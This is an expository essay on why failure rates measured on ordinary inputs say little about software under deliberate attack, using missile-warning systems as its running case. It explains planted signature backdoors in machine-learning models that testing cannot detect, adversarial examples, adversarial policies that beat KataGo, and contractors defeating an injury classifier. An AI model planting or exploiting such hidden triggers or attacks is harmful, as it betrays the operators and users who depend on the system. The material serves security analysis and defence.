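Computer scientists have long known that some algorithms run fast on average but very slowly on inputs chosen to slow them down. Quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, picks one item as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part the same way. If the splits are fairly even, it finishes quickly. On 4,096 items in random order, textbook quicksort makes about 57,000 comparisons on average. If the pivot is always close to the smallest item, each split removes only an item or two, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) explains that most programmers ignore this worst case because it is extremely unlikely when either the data or the choice of pivots is random. But most versions of quicksort choose pivots by a fixed rule, so their speed depends entirely on the data.

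*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) describes an automatic method for producing the bad data. Quicksort compares items only by calling a separate function, and McIlroy wrote a version of that function that makes up its answers during the sort. The items start without values. When quicksort compares two items that still have none, the function gives one of them a value higher than any it has already assigned, and it treats all the items still without values as larger. It tries to assign the pivot's value early, so that almost every other item turns out to be larger than the pivot and the split is as uneven as possible.

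McIlroy's method forced the sorting programs in two versions of Unix to make about n²/4 comparisons for n items. One program used the median of three items as its pivot, a common precaution against lists already in order, but it did no better than the other. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, lists the results for 4,096 items.

| Sorting method | Comparisons under McIlroy's attack |
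|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Quicksort as improved by Bentley and McIlroy | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Quicksort with random pivots needed almost 150 times its usual average number of comparisons. Random pivots protect against an adversary who must fix the list in advance, because nobody can know which list will be bad. They fail here because McIlroy's function sets the values in response to the comparisons. Heapsort held up because its design limits the number of comparisons for every possible list, and introsort held up because it switches to such a method when quicksort goes badly. Both have a worst-case guarantee, which measurements of average speed could not have provided.

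### Could the profile include attacks?

An operational profile is a probability distribution over inputs, so engineers might include attacks in it. They could record real attacks or hire people to attack the system, then estimate a failure rate for the mixture of ordinary and hostile inputs.

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) explored, and hoped to show, that security could be described with numbers like those used for reliability, with the attacker's effort in place of time. Each number would hold for a stated "threatening environment", made up of the attackers, their behaviour and normal use.

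Littlewood and colleagues argue that threatening environments may vary more than ordinary ones because attackers create them deliberately. In reliability, engineers can in principle list every possible input, even if the list is impractically long. It may not be possible to list every attack, since the attacker's role is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". Attackers also learn, so an attack that nobody had imagined becomes more likely as they get to know the system, while a line of attack that keeps failing becomes less likely because they give it up. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile on which reliability figures depend.

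In their example of password guessing, each failed attack brings the attacker closer to success. Suppose there are n possible passwords and an attacker has tried m of them without success. The next guess succeeds with probability 1/(n − m). With 1,000 possible passwords, the chance is 1 in 1,000 at the start and 1 in 100 after 900 wrong guesses. In reliability testing, by contrast, a long run without failure increases confidence in the system. The attacker could even sell the list of wrong passwords to someone else.

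Littlewood and colleagues question their own argument, writing that "it is not clear that these considerations are overriding". Nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but did not, and an attack someone devised may look much the same to the system's owner as a freak natural event. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that nature might surprise defenders more than attackers do, since attackers and defenders share much of the same culture. They think the difficulties might be a reason to take care over the details rather than to give up on probability, and they call for experiments.

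Their doubt is reasonable as far as surprise is concerned, but an adversary also chooses inputs for their effect. A false alarm caused by an unusual reflection of sunlight does not make more such reflections likely, but an adversary who discovers an input with the same effect can send it every night until somebody fixes the program. Littlewood and colleagues themselves observe that, after a first breach, some weaknesses allow many more with little effort, so breaches come in clusters.

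Including attacks in the profile works best when a system faces many weak attackers who try similar things and learn little from one another. A bank that blocks thousands of clumsy frauds a day can estimate how many will get through tomorrow. Nuclear warning systems have a few highly capable potential adversaries, and no record of attacks exists from which to estimate what they would do. Tests with simulated attacks would support a failure rate only for the attacks the testers thought of, and an adversary could choose a different one.

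### Does a failing input exist, and can anyone find it?

A program with no reachable failing input is safe from an adversary who can only choose inputs. Such programs may exist, and engineers can sometimes prove that a small program has no fault of a given kind. But random testing cannot show that a program has no reachable failing input, because the 3/n bound on its failure rate stays above zero however many tests it passes. Even a program without programming mistakes could fail if an adversary could imitate the signals of a missile launch exactly. The program would receive the same input whether or not there was a launch, so any answer it gave would be wrong in one of the two cases.

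Cryptographic protocols are short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other. *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, describes protocols of only two to five messages in which researchers found serious faults years after publication. Anderson and Needham compare a network that an opponent controls to a computer run by Satan, which gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. They contrast this with Murphy's computer, which ordinary engineers program and where things go wrong only by accident.

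One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a protocol that Needham published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Two users, Alice and Bob, prove their identities by exchanging encrypted random numbers in three messages. Seventeen years later, Gavin Lowe noticed that if Alice started a session with a dishonest user, Charlie, he could impersonate her to Bob. Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. He forwards Bob's reply to Alice, who decrypts the number inside and returns it to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Anderson and Needham liken this to a beginner who plays postal chess against two grandmasters and copies each one's moves to the other. A network that lost or garbled messages at random would almost never produce this sequence, so years of trouble-free use were hardly any evidence that the protocol was secure. The repair was to put the users' names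 in the messages.

A large number of faults in a program favours the attacker, who needs only one that the defender has missed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would cause a failure once in a billion hours on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with the equivalent of ten million hours of testing a year finds about 10,000 bugs in the first year, and has about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, which overstates the defender's chances under his own assumptions.

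Anderson also lists conditions that would help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs 100 times as much testing, which is still far less than the defender has. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part small enough for the defender to find every bug in it. His calculation therefore applies to large software with many faults, and may not apply to a small, carefully built program. He also assumes that the attacker searches at random, which favors the defender.

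An adversary may also not know which inputs cause a failure, because warning software is secret and outsiders cannot run a copy unless they steal one. Secrecy can protect the software, but the failure rate does not measure that protection. The program with one failing input in a trillion has the same tested rate before and after somebody leaks that input.

Deterrence has a similar limit. A government that caused the United States to see a false attack would risk a real American launch in response, which is a strong reason not to try. This deterrent does not protect against a missed attack, because a government that had already decided to launch missiles would want the warning to fail. Deterrence affects how likely an attack on the software is, but not whether the software would fail if attacked. Any estimate of that likelihood would need its own evidence.

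### Planted faults

An adversary who helps to build a system can deliberately plant a fault in it and trigger that fault later with a known input, rather than having to search for an input that makes the system fail. Littlewood and colleagues thought that deliberate breaches through such planted faults were perhaps the hardest kind to model. The adversary does nearly all the work before the system enters service, and triggering the fault afterwards is trivial, so the danger cannot be estimated from hours of operation.

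*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing can fail completely to detect a planted fault, or backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The program does well when the bank checks its accuracy on a random sample of applications. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

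A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret string of n bits. For each group, the program computes one bit that depends on which numbers in the group are negative. If all n bits match the secret string, the program ignores its normal answer and gives the one the company wants. An input chosen without knowledge of the string matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 40, that is about one in a trillion, as in the earlier example. With n = 2,048, a size that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, it is less than 10⁻⁶¹⁶. Yet the company can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, plus one more number to select the answer.

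Anyone who reads this program, or sees enough triggered inputs, can learn to use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The program treats one part of its input as a message and another part as its signature, and the backdoor opens only if the signature is valid. They prove that if secure signature schemes exist, anyone who controls the training can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester limited to submitting inputs and reading outputs can tell the altered program from the original. Even a tester who reads the whole program cannot efficiently find an input on which the two differ, and seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

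The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist, which they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. The theorem also assumes that the adversary controls the training or can alter the finished program, that the input is long enough to hold a signature, and that the testers have limited computing power. It covers only what testers can learn by submitting inputs. Someone who inspects the program may notice that it contains a signature checker, even without being able to trigger it.

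In a warning system, the adversary would also have to get the signature through the sensors. An applicant can type exact digits into a loan form, but a satellite's measurements contain noise that could spoil a signature in which every bit matters. An adversary may therefore be unable to trigger a planted fault of this exact kind from outside. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger less sensitive to noise, so noise alone does not guarantee safety.

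Inspection does not always reveal a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that no efficient inspector can detect, even with access to all the training data and every weight (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour). The adversary follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

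Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoor is a secret change that the adversary can add to any input, altering the input substantially but the output very little. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power would have almost no chance of telling a network with the backdoor from an honest one. The result requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers within a limited range. They also show that honestly trained networks of this type have pairs of very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. The adversary has an advantage because they know such a pair, while nobody else can efficiently find one under standard cryptographic assumptions. They add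 that one of the 2022 constructions gave the adversary no such advantage, because people without the key could efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the network.

Buyers can partly protect themselves by checking how the supplier trained the program, but they would have to check the random numbers as well as the data and the method. This is much harder if they rely on the supplier's expertise and not just its computers. Further training by the buyer may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

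A more surprising defence removes backdoors without finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so results wrap around at n as hours do on a clock. The program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it for the sum of the two answers. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly right. An adversary who chooses x and y gains nothing, because the program receives only randomised questions. Its inputs again follow a known random profile, so its average accuracy on that profile is what matters.

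The method needs a way to work out the answer to a chosen question from the answers to random ones. Addition allows this, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach to problems whose correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple logical rules. They make no assumptions about the program, which its author may have designed maliciously. Nobody seems to have shown that missile warning has the necessary structure. Engineers would have to use the program's answers about other, randomly chosen signals to infer whether a particular signal indicates a launch.

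## Measuring the attacker's effort instead of time

A system can run for decades without a breach if nobody attacks it, so its years of service don't show that it would resist an attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring security against attack effort, which is the time, money, skill, computing and access an adversary uses to cause a failure. An engineer might then claim that a system has a 99% chance of withstanding ten person-years of attack. Their proposal is the most developed attempt to express security as a number comparable to a failure rate.

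### The security function

Let E be the effort an attacker will have spent by the time of the next breach, meaning the next successful attack. Nobody knows E in advance, so Littlewood and colleagues treat it as random and define the security function

R(e) = P(E > e),

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. The hazard rate is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e),

where f(e) is the probability density of E. It gives the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, if the attack has failed so far.

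The simplest model assumes a constant hazard rate, λ. Then R(e) = exp(−λe), the same formula that gives the chance of running for a certain time without an accidental failure. If breaches take 100 person-years on average, the system has a 99% chance of withstanding one person-year of attack, a 90% chance of withstanding ten and a 37% chance of withstanding 100. This model is memoryless, so an attacker who has failed for a year is no closer to success than one who starts today.

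An attacker's effort includes more than time spent on the target system. It also includes private study, practice on a different system, and bribes, which take almost no time but are more likely to work if they are larger. Littlewood and colleagues count bribery and blackmail of staff as attacks, so R(e) describes a system together with the people who run it.

R(e) leaves out how likely anyone is to attack. To calculate the chance of a breach during a system's lifetime, its owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues set this question aside because the answer depends on the attackers, while resistance to a given effort is closer to a property of the system.

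### Why the memoryless model is doubtful

A constant hazard rate is plausible for accidents, since inputs keep arriving from the same profile and one input has little bearing on the next. An attacker, though, chooses what to try next. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate falls as those run out, but it rises if the attacker learns from each failure. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible passwords, the system has a 10% chance of withstanding 900 different guesses. A memoryless model with the same initial 1 in 1,000 chance would give 41%.

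Littlewood and colleagues suggested that these two tendencies might roughly cancel out. The hazard rate might also look constant to an owner if many attackers come one after another and each gives up after a small effort. They left both possibilities for experiments to test.

Attackers who share results create another difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that only the attackers' total effort matters. It would if attackers acted independently and the hazard rate were constant, so 1,000 people who each spend a day would be as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 days. But one long attack is more dangerous than many short ones if success depends on accumulated knowledge, and the thousandth attacker adds almost nothing if everyone tries the same few ideas.

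The memoryless formula is also wrong for a system with no reachable failing input. Such a system would withstand any effort spent on choosing inputs, but the formula implies that enough effort always succeeds, because e^(−λe) falls towards zero. Littlewood and colleagues allow for such a system by letting R(e) level off above zero.

A new flaw can appear to make a system weaker or stronger depending on the attacker's memory. *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, by Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, describes software that calculates the mean effort to breach a Unix system. The software maps the ways one user could gain another's privileges and gives each step a success rate per unit of effort. In an invented example, the only route to the administrator's account has two steps that average ten hours each, so the mean effort is 20 hours. A new flaw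 then opens a second route, with a first step that averages ten hours and a second that averages 100.

| Attacker | Mean effort before the new flaw | Mean effort after it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers every option and can switch routes | 20 hours | About 18.5 hours |
| Never turns back | 20 hours | 60 hours |

An attacker who is assumed never to turn back takes the slow route half the time and stays on it. Under this assumption, adding a flaw triples the system's calculated security.

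Ortalo and colleagues ran their software on a large system for more than a year. They recommend the software mainly for tracking changes in one system, and they did not expect to check its figures directly, because real attacks are too rare. Models of this kind also depend on knowing the system's flaws. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005), for example, estimates the time to break into a component from its known vulnerabilities and the attacker's skill.

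### The Chalmers experiments

In 1993, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London let students attack a working computer system to see whether they could measure the attackers' effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes this pilot, which the researchers believed was the first experiment of its kind. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server that other people kept using during the experiment. The attackers were mostly final-year engineering students with a strong interest in computers, and each had an ordinary user account. They had to work alone and report the time, resources and results of every attack. Of the 22 who came to the briefing, 13 submitted at least one report.

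Over seven weeks the students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of their methods were standard ones. All nine students who tried the most common method succeeded, and seven of them went on to take control of the whole system. Some then dropped out, disappointed that it had been so easy. The system's owner barely noticed the experiment. His only action definitely related to the attacks was to change back a password that a student had altered.

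The pilot did not produce a usable measure of effort. Olovsson and colleagues had hoped to combine skill, time and resources in a single number but could not see how. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran on all 22 workstations for about 24 hours. That effort could be counted as one day, 528 machine-hours, or the short time the student spent setting it up, and none of these counts includes the work of whoever wrote and published the program. The students also left out much of their thinking time, worked on several attacks at once and disagreed about what counted as a breach.

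*An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) later used this and similar experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Breaches are rare and mostly due to luck in the learning phase, considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, and less likely again in the innovative phase. Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as the memoryless model predicts. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) concluded that traditional reliability methods might therefore apply to security.

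The evidence for this is limited. A doctoral thesis from the same project, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), reports only that statistical tests made an exponential distribution "not improbable", and the same data may fit other distributions too. The pattern also covers only the phase in which students used standard attacks on an ordinary system. A government attacking secret, purpose-built warning software would probably spend most of its effort on the learning and innovation phases, for which Jonsson and Olovsson do not report an exponential pattern.

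### Common Criteria ratings

Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, uses a few grades of effort instead of a continuous scale. These grades of "attack potential" include Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. To grade an attack, evaluators consider how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment it needs, and look up a value for each in a table. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, from the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), explains that for certain hardware devices, evaluators score identifying a weakness and exploiting it separately, then add the two scores.

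Evaluators search public sources and the product's documents for possible weaknesses, then try to exploit those that seem within reach of the attacker in question. At one level of evaluation, the product fails if an attacker with less than Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit a weakness in the setting where customers will use the product. Evaluators do not have to look for weaknesses that would take more effort to exploit, but if they find one, they record it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. They can also disregard a weakness if the surroundings prevent attackers from exploiting it, for example because only authorised staff can touch the hardware.

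A pass therefore means that evaluators looked for a way in and found none they judged to be within the stated attacker's means. Such a way may still exist, and a pass does not give the probability that it does. A pass is also not evidence that the software can resist stronger attackers, since the evaluators may already know how one could succeed.

The grade can also overstate the effort later attackers need. Someone who reads about a weakness or buys the details from its discoverer only has to exploit it. Common Criteria acknowledges that published information and tools can substantially increase a given attacker's abilities.

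### One bug against a million

Defenders can raise the effort an attacker needs by finding and fixing flaws first, but this is slow in large software. Anderson gives the example of a program with a million bugs, each of which appears about once in a billion hours of testing. A defender who tests 10,000 times as much as the attacker has only about a 1% chance of finding the attacker's first bug within a year.

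The defender's position hardly improves with time. Anderson notes that after ten years the attacker has found about ten bugs. The defender has tested for 100 million hours and has found any particular bug with probability 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The chance that the defender has found all ten of the attacker's bugs is about one in 16 billion. To have a 95% chance of finding one particular bug, the defender would have to test for three billion hours, which would take 300 years.

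Anderson gave every bug the same failure rate to keep the example simple. The model behind it, by Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, lets the rates vary. If a bug causes a failure with probability ε on each random test, it remains undetected after t tests with probability e^(−εt). In large commercial programs, the density of bugs with rate ε is roughly k/ε, where k is a constant for the program. If testers fix every bug they find, the failure rate after t tests is

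∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = k/t.

This k/t rule holds over a wide range of t and matches the slow improvement IBM saw in its mainframe operating systems. Ten times as much testing cuts the failure rate to a tenth but removes only about 2.3 × k bugs. Brady and colleagues relate this to Murphy's law, because testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests.

The rule also gives a rough estimate of the attacker's effort. If the defender has tested for t hours, an attacker who searches at random for the same kinds of bug needs t/k hours on average to find one. If k is 1,000 (an invented value), then after ten million hours of defensive testing the attacker needs about 10,000 hours, or roughly five person-years. Doubling the defender's testing doubles the attacker's work, but the defender still has to do 1,000 times as much.

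That estimate holds only where the defender has tested. Brady and colleagues observe that when one team passes its "tested" software to another, the new testers often find important bugs quickly because they try different things. An adversary is also a new tester, and may find bugs the defender missed for the same reason. Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that evaluators paid by a product's maker are often much worse at finding flaws than those who attack it after release.

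Secrecy may help the defender a little. Anderson supposes that bugs are λ times harder to find without the program's source code, and cites an estimate of three to five for mature systems. He argues that secrecy gives commercial software no lasting advantage, because customers do most of the testing, also without the source code. Warning software has no public testers. Its developers can search for bugs with full access while adversaries cannot, so secrecy could multiply an adversary's work by λ, or by more if the adversary cannot run the program. A stolen copy with its source code would remove that advantage.

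### How effort figures expire

The effort needed to breach a system can fall sharply even if the system does not change, because effort depends on what attackers know and which tools they have. For about 20 years, for example, banks used special processors to protect cash card PINs, and few people outside the industry took any notice of them. Anderson reports that after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more and the technology became largely ineffective. An estimate of effort based on those 20 years would have been far too high.

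Artificial intelligence can also make attacks much faster. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security company's research team, describes an intruder who used AI agents to do weeks of work in less than ten hours, without needing a previously unknown flaw. SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network* puts the usual time for human operators at about two weeks. The account of how much the AI did comes partly from the intruder, who described it during negotiations and may have exaggerated. Such faster attacks could allow more attackers to exploit known flaws, including the residual vulnerabilities that evaluators leave in place because they seem too hard to use.

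Even under the memoryless model, such changes quickly undermine an effort claim. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of withstanding all the effort an adversary can make. If new tools make each unit of effort ten times as productive, that chance falls to 90%. If they make each unit 100 times as productive, the chance falls to 37%.

Defenders can use the same tools. If the tools speed up both sides' searches equally, the k/t rule implies that the attacker still needs as long as before only after the defender has repeated the earlier testing with the new tools and fixed the flaws found. Software left unchanged after certification doesn't get this benefit, while the attacker's tools keep improving. An effort claim therefore needs a date and a description of the tools it assumes, and its owner has to renew it when better tools appear.

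### A state with years to prepare

Suppose a government assigns 200 people to attack a warning system for five years, or 1,000 person-years of effort. The system's owner wants a 99% chance of withstanding the attack. Under the memoryless model, the mean effort to breach the system would have to be about 100,000 person-years.

The owner could hire friendly attackers to test this. The 3/n bound then applies with person-years in place of hours. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the friendly attackers would have to work for about 300,000 person-years without succeeding, 300 times the adversary's total effort. If they matched the adversary's 1,000 person-years and never succeeded, the owner could claim only, at the same confidence, that the system had at least a 5% chance of withstanding that effort again. These calculations also assume that the friendly attackers are as skilled and well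 equipped as the real ones.

Littlewood and colleagues foresaw this problem. Because attempts to evaluate ultra-high reliability had been so unsuccessful, they recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to test the theory.

A state can also do much of its work out of the owner's sight, for example on a copy of the software or a similar system. An owner who has seen no attacks therefore cannot tell whether nobody has tried or an adversary has spent years preparing and is waiting for the right moment. The owner may not hear about flaws that others discover, either. Anderson imagines an American intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows. It could report the flaw and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and be able to spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese.

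The total effort also depends on the easiest route. An owner might show that breaking a particular code would take more computing than any state possesses, but a state could instead bribe an operator or plant a fault during development. A claim about one route still helps the owner see which routes need more protection. Effort claims can also help to compare two designs, or to show that a system is too hard for criminals and amateurs to attack.

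For commercial systems, it may be enough to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Littlewood and colleagues mention that people often judge codes this way, by comparing the cost of reading the data with its value to the attacker. The comparison is much less reassuring for nuclear warning, because a government that had decided to launch a nuclear attack might value a few minutes without warning more than anything it would have to spend to get them.

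## Learned classifiers that rarely err on average and fail under attack

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as sensor tracks into missiles and false tracks. Many classifiers learn their rules from examples. Researchers can attack a learned classifier thousands of times and compare its error rate under attack with its error rate on ordinary inputs. These comparisons are the most direct measurements of how much more often a program can fail when someone is trying to make it fail.

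### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that a person can't distinguish from the first.

Adversarial examples belong to the classifier's failure region, but nobody can list that region, because a learned classifier has no specification that gives the right answer for every input. A sorting program does have a specification. Its output must contain the same items as its input, in order, and another program can check this. Nobody has written such a rule for "panda" or "missile launch", which is the main reason to use machine learning for these tasks. Developers have only examples that people have labelled. There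 are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour pictures of just 32 by 32 pixels, so even millions of labelled pictures cover almost none of them. A high test score does not show that the classifier is right about the rest. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded from early attacks that classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels.

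Researchers work around the missing specification by considering only small changes to labelled examples. If a change to an image of a panda is too small to make it an image of anything else, any answer other than "panda" is a failure. This specifies the right answer only in a small neighbourhood around each labelled example.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the first adversarial examples for deep networks. They used a computer to search for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every picture they tried. One of their networks read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Changes with a typical size of 0.058, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every digit. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, so a test using only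 random noise would have missed the weakness. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

These attacks alter the input to a finished classifier. An adversary can also plant a fault by tampering with the training data, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats as a separate threat.

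### Accuracy with and without an attack

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Most other early defences failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues counted hundreds of papers on defences published since 2013. They knew of only one whose figures a third party had confirmed, and it was on adversarial training.

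Researchers now compare defences on a public benchmark, RobustBench, which runs the same four attack methods, together called AutoAttack, on every classifier. The attacker may change each colour value in a picture by a few levels out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended classifiers on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The newest classifier on the benchmark dates from 2024. The table shows the most robust classifier for each of three sets of pictures.

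| Pictures | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack | Best undefended classifier, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 levels | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 levels | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raises the error rate of the best defended classifier from about 6% to 25%. The best undefended classifier makes only about a thirteenth as many mistakes on ordinary pictures, so a buyer who looked only at the ordinary error rate would choose the undefended one. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared only networks of identical design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

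For about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 pictures, AutoAttack found a nearby input that the classifier got wrong. That proportion is not the failure rate of a system under attack, because an adversary who could choose the picture as well as the change would pick one from that quarter and succeed every time. The true proportion may also be higher, since a different attack might succeed where AutoAttack's four attacks did not.

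### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go is a harder test of the claim that good average performance does not protect against an adversary. The best Go programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

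Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

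A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without look-ahead. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo with ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

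The adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it had found a specific weakness in KataGo that professionals and enthusiasts had apparently never exploited, although they had used the program since 2019. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The Defense Innovation Unit's proposed warning software would attach a confidence score to each alert, and this result is a reason not to rely on such scores when an adversary may have chosen the input.

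From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but further training raised its win rate to 47% against a 2023 version of KataGo with 4,096 search steps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. For the second defence, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

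| Defence | Search steps per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other attacks were variations on the ring. These variations look much alike to a person and are equally easy to counter, but a program that had learned to defeat one often lost to the next.

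The defences did increase the attacker's work. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Still, the adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely.

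### A text classifier built to miss almost nothing

KataGo's developers had not originally designed it to withstand attack. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), by contrast, tried in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* to build a classifier that would almost never miss an injury in a story. The classifier received three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. They chose this task because people without special training can recognise a failure.

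The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then improved it over three rounds of attack. In the first round, paid contractors wrote passages that contained injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, the contractors used a tool that suggested wording changes. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training examples and retrained the classifier.

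To measure ordinary reliability, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. They set the classifier to reject any passage it scored as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. To measure resistance to attack, they timed how long the contractors took to find a failure.

| | Before the attack rounds | After the attack rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
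| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test showed no difference between the two classifiers, although one took about twice as long to defeat as the other. The test set contained about one missed injury per 50,000 passages. A person reading passages at random, at ten seconds each, would need about 140 hours to come across one, while a contractor trying to cause a failure needed less than an hour with either classifier.

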